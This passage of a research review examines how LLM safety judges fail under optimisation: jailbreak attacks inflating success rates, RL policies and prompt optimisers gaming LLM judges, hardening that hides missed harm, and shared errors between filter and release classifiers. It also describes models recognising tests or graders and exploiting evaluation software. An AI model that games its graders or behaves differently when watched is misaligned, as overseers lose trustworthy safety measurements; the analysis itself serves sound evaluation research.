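The team expected attacks to collect more false positives the more they relied on a judge, so they sorted the five methods accordingly:

| Attack | Method, in outline | Use of a judge, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged and samples several replies | None |
| GCG | Optimises added text so that the target starts to agree | None |
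| PAIR | A second language model revises the request after each reply | None |
| Best-of-N | Tries many randomly altered versions and keeps the highest-scoring reply | Implicit |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Adds a judge's verdict to GCG's objective | Explicit |

PAIR does not belong in this table's group of methods that work independently of judge feedback, because the paper describes it as revising prompts with feedback from a safety judge. That group is therefore not a true baseline without a judge. GCG and GCG-REINFORCE are a better comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the optimiser uses a judge's verdict.

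The team tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, balanced so that half of the replies for each combination of attack and model were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right half the time, and many of the judges did hardly better. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On direct prompts, HarmBench's own classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma.

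A badly chosen threshold could produce figures like these, so the team also assessed the scores using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at any threshold. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the area for the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 on GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 on GCG.

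One would expect this order if a judge's feedback steers an attack towards replies that judges misjudge. However, the result covers only one judge and one target, and JailJudge may not have been the judge used inside the attack. Direct prompting, which involves no optimisation, was also among the hardest attacks to judge for the same target. Sampling many replies and keeping the ones that a judge flags seems enough to produce cases that are hard to judge.

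#### Success rates before and after correction

The false positives also changed which attack looked best. The team corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. For example, a reported rate of 90% with a precision of 22% would become about 20%. In the paper's opening comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it, so anyone using the reported rates to choose the strongest attack for a release test would have chosen the weakest.

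The corrected rates are rough because multiplying by precision assumes that each goal counted as broken has only one flagged reply. A goal may have several, and only one of them needs to be harmful. If errors are independent and precision is 22%, a set of five flagged replies contains at least one harmful reply about 71% of the time. Relatedly, the team advise researchers to collect several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, since one odd phrase in the target's answers could cause the judge to make the same error every time. The true rate for a heavily sampled attack may therefore lie between the reported figure and the corrected one.

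#### Harm that stays flat

The team followed several attacks from start to finish and found no trend towards more harmful replies in later attempts, although optimisation should produce one if it works as intended. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly level, the judges' scores didn't rise consistently, and the replies didn't become easier to judge. The team suggests that the attacks may be optimising for noise in a judge's scores that has little to do with harm.

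The evidence for that reading is weaker than it looks. Every reply in this analysis had already passed StrongREJECT's threshold, so a flat line means only that the share of harmful replies among the flagged ones stayed the same. If an attack doubled the number of flagged replies without changing that share, the number of harmful replies would also double, and the line would still be flat. In an appendix, the team partly acknowledge this, saying that the filter probably removed many refusals, which would explain why harm was already fairly high at the start and didn't increase. Another explanation they mention is that attacks stop a model from refusing without making what it then writes any more harmful.

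Neither the proxy score nor true quality moved consistently here, unlike in the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues measured, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. The flat judge scores might be evidence that the attacks didn't exploit a judge, but discarding everything below 0.5 would hide much of any rise.

#### What "near chance" covers

The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than the data support. The team measured accuracy on a subset of replies that one judge had already flagged, balanced between harmful and harmless. Ordinary outputs are much easier to classify. Suppose an attack produces 9,000 plain refusals, which a judge always classifies correctly, and 1,000 difficult replies, of which it gets only half right, no better than chance. Its accuracy over all 10,000 is 95%. The high scores in earlier validation studies and the near-random scores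 here can therefore both be correct.

The harmless half of the subset also consists entirely of replies that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged as harmful, which puts judges with similar weaknesses at a disadvantage to judges with unrelated ones. The labels don't cover the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the unflagged replies. The team left these out because of the cost, since almost all of them would have been obvious refusals. This is a serious gap for a release test, because false negatives are the errors that let a dangerous model through.

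The test is unfair as a measure of judges in general, but it is close to what a red team faces. Flagged replies are the ones a red team reads, counts and uses for further training, and most of those in this sample were false alarms.

As a partial remedy, the team propose testing only on the 41 requests that judges labelled most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. They chose these requests using the same labels they used to calculate the 70%, so part of the improvement is probably luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Their study also leaves out models with special defences, multi-turn conversations and all proprietary models. They excluded proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests for judgement often led to suspended accounts.

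### School mathematics, where the answer is known

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured exactly how often reinforcement learning exploits a judge. The study used maths problems because their answers can be marked right or wrong, whereas people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Another language model acted as judge. It saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward rose with the judge's confidence in "yes". A false positive here is a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

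The table shows what happened to the 0.5-billion model over 150 training steps. Both quantities come from problems that Wang kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Share of answers accepted by the judge | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
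| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| The correct answer | no judge | 0.33 → 0.32 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so the model would have seemed much better to anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts. At least 66% of the final answers must have been wrong but accepted, compared with at least 24% at the start.

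The accepted mistakes looked like ordinary text, not strange strings of symbols. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gives it a score of 0.82. Mistakes like this are hard to filter out because the text is normal apart from the error.

#### Stronger judges

The 7-billion Qwen judge was the most robust, and neither model's accuracy fell under it, but the share of the smaller model's wrong answers that it accepted rose from 16% to 47%. Wang had set each judge's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, and did not change it afterwards. A model's true performance can therefore stay level while its judge becomes much less reliable on the model's new answers.

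Across twelve combinations of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges were also fooled less than smaller ones in the same model family, but size was a poor guide when comparing judges from different families. Wang measures how far a judge's false-positive rate has moved from its starting value towards 100%. Among three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate had moved 37% of the way for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

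#### The control with a perfect reward

To test whether the judges had prevented the models from improving, Wang repeated the training with the correct answer as the reward and tested the results on 500 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). It had made no detectable gain under any judge, so the imperfect reward did limit this model's improvement.

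With the perfect reward, the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its failure to improve under a judge can't be attributed to the judge. Its declines can be, since accuracy stayed at 0.32 with the perfect reward but fell to 0.09 and 0.02 with the weakest judges. The drop to 0.25 under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge is smaller and less certain, because one measurement on 200 problems has a standard error of about three points.

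In eleven of the twelve combinations, the models' answers became more accurate at first during training, when they were sampled randomly and so sometimes included unlikely words. Accuracy did not detectably improve on the held-out problems, where the models always picked the most likely next word. In the four cases that Wang checked, training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the model was already most likely to give. The control with the perfect reward had the same effect. An attacker's success rate could also rise this way, if it more consistently repeated attacks it could already produce without finding new ones.

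#### Do the mistakes fool another judge?

Wang then took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters. On his scale, zero means that the Llama judge accepts these answers no more often than it accepted wrong answers before training. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one model and −0.18 for the other, so they hardly transferred. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36.

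Although the transfer scores were low (0.05 and −0.18), the Llama judge still accepted nearly half of the mistakes that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, because it already accepted 45% of the smaller model's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's before training. Using it as a second check would therefore have exposed only about half of these mistakes, and fewer of those that got past the stronger judges. An error that fools a good judge is plausibly more likely to be hard for other judges to catch. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one Llama model, and some of the answers that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge were correct ones that the scoring program had misread.

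The model in Wang's experiment writes the text that the judge reads. A red-teaming attacker has less control over the classifier's input, because the attacker writes only the prompt and the target model writes the reply. This makes Wang's experiment less like adversarial search and more like safety training, in which a classifier scores the target's own replies.

The experiments were also small. Wang used one task and one training recipe, with no drift penalty, and ran each combination two to four times. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang says he checked the figures and read all the answer samples.

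### Reports from systems in use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happened over several months in working systems, mostly for reviewing contracts. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. A judge provides some of the scores.

In one case, the judge had to decide whether an agent's explanation of a contract problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser found that certain keywords made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding problems. The optimiser found the keywords without being told about them, because they raised the score more easily than better analysis would have.

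Another failure came from the software that read a judge model's output. The judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and an optimiser was rewriting its instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded a 3 for everything without reporting an error. Since a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version. A safety classifier also depends on code that reads its verdicts, and a search for attacks can exploit mistakes in that code too.

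Later work on the same judge shows how easy it is to overestimate a classifier. Wahi tuned the judge's instructions on 15 code directories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, which includes those 15, the same instructions matched 51.9% of the time. If the original 15 still matched at 80%, the rate on the other 39 was only about 41%.

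This is overfitting to a small sample, and no attacker was involved. It matters here because developers often tune a judge on a small labelled set, and agreement on that set is weak evidence of how the judge will do elsewhere. The size of the drop is uncertain because senior engineers had rated only the 15 directories. The reference ratings for the other 39 came from a language model tuned to agree with the engineers, so some of the disagreement may be due to that model's errors.

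The judge was also hard to improve. Four rounds of clearer definitions, stricter rules and added checks left agreement no better than the original 46.3%. Only making the judge write its reasons before its score helped, raising agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. These results are good evidence that such failures occur in practice, but they come from single runs on small test sets in one developer's systems, without control groups, so they give little indication of how often the failures occur.

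### When exploitation was small

When Beutel and colleagues trained attackers on the Moderation API alone, the attacks succeeded according to that classifier but not according to the rule-based judgement. For their general-purpose attacker, Padmakumar and colleagues reported no significant exploitation of the judge when the scoring rubrics varied. They reported more exploitation when a single detector supplied the reward.

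A plausible reason for the difference is that a fixed detector rewards the same mistake every time, so an attacker that finds one can use it for every goal. If the rubric changes with the goal, a reply that wrongly satisfies one rubric may get no reward under the next. An attacker trained on many goals then has more to gain from actually making the target misbehave.

Varied rubrics protect less well against errors in the judge model itself. If the judge tends to overrate long or confident replies, it may do so under every rubric, and the attacker can learn to elicit such replies whatever the goal. The team's evaluation on the training goals also reused the rubrics, so it would have repeated any mistake in them. Their result is still the best reason to think that heavy exploitation is avoidable, because the attacker was under real optimisation pressure and other developers could copy the safeguard,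 which was a change to the reward.

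## What fails when the same classifier also decides release

Varied rubrics may keep an attacker from exploiting its judge very much, but the developer still has to check whether they worked. The release test ought to provide that check. It can't if the classifier that guided the optimisation also grades the test. The argument has four steps:

1. The classifier misjudges some outputs.
2. Optimisation against the classifier moves towards outputs that it misjudges.
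3. The release test uses the same classifier, or one with the same errors.
4. The release result therefore can't reveal those errors.

The conclusion would hold even without optimisation, since no test can show mistakes in the labels it relies on. But optimisation changes how common those mistakes are. A developer may know that a classifier misses 10% of harmful replies in ordinary use, and allow for that. After a model is trained against the classifier, the classifier may miss a far larger share, and the developer could not tell this from the 10% figure.

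Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that read images and text to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about a picture. The reward depended only on the reply's form and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model that took no part in the training judged the results. For the smallest model, the reward rose while the judged quality fell by almost one point on a ten-point scale, and the judge classed 42.6% of the replies as exploiting the reward. The share was higher still among replies that earned more reward than the starting model's reply to the same question. The difference between the two shares shrank when the reward also depended on the answer's content. The form-only reward was crude and probably much easier to exploit than a good safety classifier.

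### When accuracy is enough

A good classifier might make too few mistakes to matter. To see when that is true, let h be the share of outputs that are really harmful, r the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmful. Then

reported rate − true rate = f(1 − h) − (1 − r)h

The term f(1 − h) is the share of all replies that are false positives, and (1 − r)h is the share that are false negatives. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, these were 4.5% and 2%, so the reported rate was 2.5 percentage points too high.

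Suppose that a developer will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its outputs are harmful, and that the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 15% of a model's outputs are harmful, the reported rate is about 13.6%, and the developer correctly rejects the model. Suppose that another model has 2% harmful outputs, but most are of a kind that the classifier misses, so recall is only 20%. The reported rate is then about 0.5%, and the developer releases the model.

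The accuracy objection therefore holds for some decisions. An ordinary classifier can be good enough to reject a model that plainly fails, or to follow large changes early in development. Approval is harder because a low reported rate can mean either that the model is safe or that the classifier has low recall. The objection also holds where ordinary code can check the outcome exactly, as it could when GPT-Red's attacks tried to extract a secret number.

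Published accuracy figures rarely settle the matter, because r and f depend on which outputs are being judged. For example, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did barely better than chance on a balanced set of flagged replies to attacks.

### Which way the errors go

The direction of the error depends on whether the optimiser raises or lowers the classifier's score. Adversarial search raises the score, so harmless replies with mistakenly high scores count as successful attacks. This increases f among the collected replies and makes the target model look less safe than it is. Hardening, safety training and filtering lower the score by removing the harmful outputs that the classifier detects. The harmful outputs it misses remain, so r falls among the remaining outputs and the model looks safer than it is.

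Technical faults should also be handled differently in attack search and in release decisions. In the bank's red-teaming system, Liu and colleagues score an empty reply or a verdict that the software can't read as fully compliant, so that a fault can't earn the attacker a reward. They exclude these cases from training and track them separately. A release test that copied the scoring but not the exclusion would count every such case as safe.

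Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tried to distinguish leaving false negatives behind from creating new ones. They trained two small chat models to be safer, mostly using the commercial judge Jev to supply the reward. They then used two other judges, not used in training, to look for harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. In all 11 runs where the reward followed Jev's probability of harm, such replies became rarer by the main outside judge's count. In the principal run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the replies to harmful prompts. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so although the models became safer, Jev missed a larger share of the harmful replies that remained.

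An all-or-nothing reward had a worse effect. A reply earned one point if Jev put its probability of harm below 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The attack success rate on HarmBench, which has its own classifier, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen only an improvement. This matters for release because a developer who hardens a model until no output crosses the threshold is using something close to the all-or-nothing reward.

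The size of that rise is uncertain. Two annotators read 200 replies from other runs, in which the reward had followed the probability. They found harm in only 13.3% of the replies that Jev had confidently passed but the main outside judge had flagged. Lee and colleagues estimate that the outside judges overstated the missed harm by a factor of seven to nine, but nobody checked the all-or-nothing runs by hand.

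### Are false positives only a form of caution?

If search makes a model look worse than it is, the error is a reasonable safety margin when the result can only delay a release and a person reads each alarm before anyone acts on it. But developers also train on what the search finds. Each false positive then trains the model to change a harmless reply, and enough of them can teach it to refuse harmless requests. People who keep finding false alarms may also raise the threshold to get rid of them, which lets more harmful outputs through.

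The classifier's errors can also harm particular groups. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, to remove toxic documents from a language model's training data. Such classifiers tend to give high toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions certain identities or uses certain dialects. Models trained on the filtered data became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, so these false positives shouldn't be counted as a safety margin.

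Welbl and colleagues noticed early that using the same classifier for filtering and evaluation is a problem. They trained a separate classifier to filter the finished model's outputs so that they would not use Perspective API for both. They did filter the training data with Perspective API, however, because it matched the final measure most closely. Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, but after the strongest interventions they often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores. If the final classifier differs from the one in the filter, false positives can therefore survive filtering and make up much of what is still flagged.

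### One model from search to release

An invented example shows both errors in the same model. A developer runs adversarial search on 1,000 goals and keeps the highest-scoring reply for each. Careful readers would find 100 of these replies harmful. The classifier catches 80 of them, misses 20 and flags 220 harmless ones, so it reports 300 failures.

The developer then hardens the model until the classifier no longer flags any of the 300. Of the 80 real failures, 60 become harmless and 20 turn into replies that are still harmful but now score below the threshold. The 20 failures that the classifier missed at the start produce no training signal and stay as they were. The release test uses the same classifier and covers the same goals:

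| | Reported failures | Real failures | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 300 | 100 | 220 | 20 |
| Release test after hardening | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The model's real failures have fallen by 60%, but the reported fall is 100%, partly because the starting figure was too high and partly because the final one is too low. Testing on new goals of the same kind would not expose this error if the hardening carried over to them, because the classifier would pass the same sort of harmful reply.

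If the developer instead ran a fresh search against the hardened model as part of the release test, there would be new false positives as well as the old false negatives. The total could be too high or too low. It could even be 40, with all 40 reported failures false and every real failure missing from the list.

### The case of MART

A system from Meta comes close to this example. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker and a target model against each other over several rounds. A reward model scored the safety of each reply. Prompts whose replies scored low went into the attacker's training data, and replies that scored high for both safety and helpfulness went into the target's. The same reward model scored the final evaluation, where a safety score below 0.5 counted as a violation. Ge and colleagues recognised that the target might overfit to the reward model's preferences,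 so they also asked human annotators to flag harmful replies.

The table gives the share of replies counted as violations on SafeEval, the team's own set of adversarial prompts, which they kept out of training.

| Target model | Reward model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| After hardening | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2.1% | 4.2% |

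Hardening removed 85% of the violations according to the reward model, but only a little over half according to the annotators. If the annotators were right, the reward model wrongly flagged at least 14% of the original model's replies and missed at least 40% of the hardened model's harmful replies. This is the expected order, with false positives before hardening and missed violations after it.

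These results don't show that hardening caused the misses. The reward model's violation rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also only about half the annotators' rates, and the study trained neither model against it. Well-trained models may fail in subtler ways that a classifier is more likely to overlook. On a second set of prompts, Anthropic Harmless, the reward model still overstated the hardened model's violation rate, at 6.9% against the annotators' 4.9%. Whatever caused the misses on SafeEval, the reward model's own figures gave no sign that it had gone from overstating violations to understating them.

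### Does using one classifier make results comparable?

MART also provides the best evidence for keeping a single classifier. The reward model and the annotators ranked all five models in the same order on both sets of prompts, so a developer who only wanted to know which model was safer could have relied on either.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this under certain conditions. Suppose that two models have true failure rates h₁ and h₂, and that the classifier has the same recall r and the same false-positive rate f on both. The difference between their reported rates is

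(r − f)(h₁ − h₂)

As long as the classifier's recall r is larger than its false-positive rate f, the safer model gets the lower reported rate. The reported difference between two models is the real difference multiplied by r − f, which can't exceed 1, so the reported difference is never larger than the real one. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, for instance, a real difference of 10 points appears as 7.5.

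In MART, the reward model's scores showed a fall of 26.6 points, while the annotators' ratings showed one of 9.2. If the annotators' figures are close to the truth, the reward model's error rates must have differed before and after hardening. The ranking still held because the real differences were large enough, but this wasn't guaranteed.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects cases in which a judge's error rate differs between models, even though nobody had optimised those models against the judge. Two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, frequently mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for harmful ones. They rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates may also differ between attacks, because some attacks may provoke more of the confused replies that judges tend to misread, and so appear more successful than they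 are.

The old classifier's figures are therefore still worth reporting for consistency, particularly for following one model over time. But consistency is a poor reason to base a release on them after hardening a model against that classifier, because hardening is likely to change the classifier's error rates on that model but not on the one it's compared with.

### A filter and a release test with the same errors

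If a deployed filter and the release test use the same classifier at the same threshold, the test can't measure how many harmful outputs get past the filter. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, and the filter catches 180. The other 20 reach users. When the developer runs the release test on the outputs that got past the filter, it reports zero failures, because the filter has already blocked everything the classifier labels harmful. The test would also report zero if 2 or 2,000 harmful outputs had got past.

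What another classifier would find depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. All three classifiers in this table have a recall of 90% on the original 200 harmful outputs:

| Classifier in the release test | Harmful outputs found, out of the 20 | Still missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in the filter | 0 | 20 |
| A second one with unrelated errors | 18 | 2 |
| A second one that misses 60% of the same items | 8 | 12 |

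The three classifiers would have the same recall on a benchmark containing all 200 harmful outputs. Their recall differs only on the 20 outputs that the filter let through, which are the ones that matter for release. An overlap of 60% is plausible. When Lee and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3 on 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, it missed 15. It would have missed about three if the two classifiers' errors had been unrelated.

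Lowering the same classifier's threshold for the release test helps a little. It would flag outputs that only just passed the filter, but not those the classifier scores as clearly harmless. Lee and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. When they accepted Jev's verdicts at a confidence of 0.93 or more, it passed 11.2% of the replies that people had labelled harmful. Requiring 0.99 cut this to 1.9%, but 63% of all replies then needed a second judge.

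A second classifier also produces false positives. If the classifier with unrelated errors wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 harmless outputs, it will report 116 failures, of which 18 are real. That is much better than a report of zero, because somebody can read the 116 outputs and find the 18 harmful ones. But 116 is still a bad estimate of how many harmful outputs reach users.

The example also assumes that the developer knows the filter's recall on harmful outputs. Developers often estimate recall from a set of harmful requests, including many that the target model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that check requests before the model answers them. Each monitor was between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. A filter that stops 90% of harmful requests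 on a benchmark may therefore stop far fewer of those that would lead to a harmful reply. Karne also found that, in 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors, the two missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

### Does human review solve the problem?

Human review of the important cases before release works if someone chooses those cases independently of the classifier. If reviewers read only what the classifier flags, they can remove false positives but will never see a false negative. In the filter example, the release test flags nothing, so they have nothing to read. Reviewers who read a random 500 of the outputs that got past the filter would find about one of the 20 harmful ones on average, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none.

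The way reviewers work also matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a careful procedure for comparing an automated evaluator with existing human labels. The two disagreed on 84 replies, where the evaluator appeared to have missed 74 failures and raised 10 false alarms. Reviewers then read all 84 again, seeing only the request and the reply. They confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms, and found that the evaluator had been right about the other 18.

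Hiding the verdicts kept the reviewers from deferring to the evaluator or the first labeller. But rereading only the disagreements can only reduce the evaluator's error count. If the evaluator and the first labeller had both passed a harmful reply, the evaluator's verdict was still counted as correct. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would show how often this happens.

Human labels also have limits. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The final labels marked as harmful ten of the replies that the classifier had confidently passed, but the two annotators had not independently agreed on any of them. Some of the apparent false negatives may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, which a written definition of harm would help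 resolve more than another classifier would.

### Contamination, preference leakage and test recognition

Other faults in a test can make a model look safer than it is. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and sorted the evidence on contaminated tests, automated judges and the optimisation of imperfect rewards into separate groups. They regard all three as cases where a measure diverges from what it should measure, but caution that symptoms alone don't identify which kind of Goodhart failure has occurred. A suspiciously good safety score can likewise have several causes that need different remedies.

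**Contamination** means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the target model's training data. The model may then respond safely to those questions and fail on others. As with overfitting to a fixed set of prompts, the labels may all be correct, so the remedy is new questions. Using the same classifier for both search and release calls for a different remedy, an independent classifier.

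Llama 2-Chat's result on Anthropic Harmless is a borderline case. The reward model counted only 0.7% of its replies as violations. Ge and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model's training data included the training part of the same dataset. The test prompts were in a separate part, so any advantage would come more from familiarity with that kind of question than from knowing the answers. Human annotators also gave Llama 2-Chat the lowest violation rate of the five models, at 1.6%, so the classifier's errors can't fully explain the low rate. They may still contribute to it, because the reward model also came from the Llama 2 project.

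**Preference leakage** is a judge's tendency to favour models related to it, such as a "student" model trained on text that the judge wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports this bias in most of the model pairs it tested. It was strongest for the smallest students, whereas contamination typically affects larger models more. The bias can occur even if the judge was never used in a search or in hardening. One way to distinguish it from overlap is to have the judge grade an unrelated model that someone has optimised against it, because only overlap would give that model an advantage.

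The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a small Qwen3 model that was trained with a Qwen3Guard classifier in the reward, then judged by both WildGuard and a much larger Qwen3 model. The larger model belongs to the same family as the model it graded, which could produce preference leakage, and as the classifier in the reward, whose errors it might share. It was the stricter judge, although one would expect both problems to make it lenient. When the trained model answered without a reasoning step, the larger model rated 86.5% of its replies safe, while WildGuard rated 98.1% safe. The gap may reflect different standards of harm, and it doesn't rule out a smaller bias toward leniency. It does show that knowing a judge's model family is not enough to predict which way it will err. The choice of judge could also have decided release, since a developer who required 95% would have released the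 model only if they used WildGuard's figure.

**Test recognition** occurs when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Here too the labels may be correct, since the model did behave safely during the test. Neither a new classifier nor new but obviously artificial questions would reveal the change in behaviour. Researchers look for it by comparing how the model behaves when it appears to be monitored with how it behaves when it appears not to be.

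The borderline case is a model that recognises the grader. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, on systems that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. Suppose a model sees its grader's instructions and writes a harmful reply in a form that this grader will pass. The model has recognised the test, and the grader has made a mistake. An independent classifier could find the mistake in the saved replies. To find out whether the model was responding to the grader, the developer would have to rerun the test with the instructions hidden and compare the results.

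## What makes one evaluator independent of another

A second classifier can expose the first one's mistakes only where it doesn't make them too. The errors of two classifiers, A and B, are independent if, among outputs with the same true label, an error by A tells us nothing about whether B errs:

P(A errs and B errs | true label) = P(A errs | true label) × P(B errs | true label)

If classifiers A and B each miss 10% of harmful replies and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful replies get past both. A release test mainly requires that an error by A not make an error by B more likely. If it makes an error by B less likely, even fewer harmful replies get past both.

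The formula holds the true label fixed because classifiers often make more errors on one label than the other. Suppose that A and B each miss 20% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent within each label. On a test set that is half harmful, each errs on 11% of the items. Someone who ignored the labels would expect both to err on the same item 1.2% of the time. The actual rate is 2.0%, and the excess would wrongly suggest that the classifiers' errors are dependent even within each label.

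Whether two classifiers, A and B, are independent also depends on which replies they judge. They may err independently on ordinary replies but make the same mistakes on replies collected by a search. For release, the relevant figure is how often B is also wrong when A misjudges one of these collected replies.

### Differences that fall short of independence

Developers seldom know this figure. They usually rely on differences in lineage, which means the base model, training data, labels and instructions that went into a classifier. Any one of these differences can leave a lot in common:

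| Difference between two classifiers | What they may still share |
|---|---|
| Weights, from separate training runs | Base model, data, labels and instructions |
| Base model | Training labels, and much of the same web text |
| Training data | The person or model that supplied the labels |
| Instruction | The underlying model and the gaps in its knowledge |
| Team | Public datasets, popular base models and the same difficult cases |

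These differences can reduce shared errors and are easier to arrange than a large labelling study. But independence is a matter of which outputs the classifiers get wrong, not how someone built them.

### HarmBench's two classifiers

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to keep the classifier used during the search separate from the one used for the final score. Several earlier attack methods had used the same classifier for both. HarmBench forbids optimisation against its test classifier and supplies a separate "validation" classifier for methods that need to check their attempts as they go.

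To make the test classifier, the team wrote instructions for GPT-4 and adjusted them until its labels agreed well with human ones. GPT-4 then labelled replies from 10 to 20 chatbots. The team trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on the cases where its labels differed from GPT-4's, and repeated this 15 times. For the validation classifier, they fine-tuned a different base model, Mistral 7B, on half of the same training set. The two classifiers differ in size, weights and base model, but both learned from GPT-4's labels and could have inherited the same mistakes.

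On a set of human-labeled replies, the test classifier made 41 errors and the validation classifier made 51, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the classifiers are "distinct enough" for the test score to remain valid when a search uses the validation classifier.

The set contained 600 replies. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, we would expect about 3.5 shared errors (51 × 41 / 600). The actual number is more than seven times as high. A higher error rate on one label can't explain this. Roughly half of the replies were harmful, so even if both classifiers had made all their errors on the harmful replies, or all on the harmless ones, chance would produce only about 7 shared errors.

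The test classifier was wrong on 51% of the replies that the validation classifier misjudged, and on 3% of the replies that the validation classifier judged correctly. If the same proportion held for a search that exploited the validation classifier, about half of the mistakes it exploited would also count as successes in the final score. That is better than reusing one classifier, but it only weakly supports the claim that the two classifiers are "distinct enough".

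The published figures are also inconsistent. The validation classifier is reported to agree with human labels 88.6% of the time, which would mean about 68 errors on 600 replies, not 51. With 68 errors, 4.7 shared errors would be expected by chance. If the count of 26 shared errors is right, the test classifier would be wrong on 38% of the replies that the validation classifier misjudged. The overlap is far above chance with either error count.

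### Some items are hard for everyone

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in redundant software. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently and rarely, the chance that most of them fail at once shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development doesn't deliver this. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. If we draw two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

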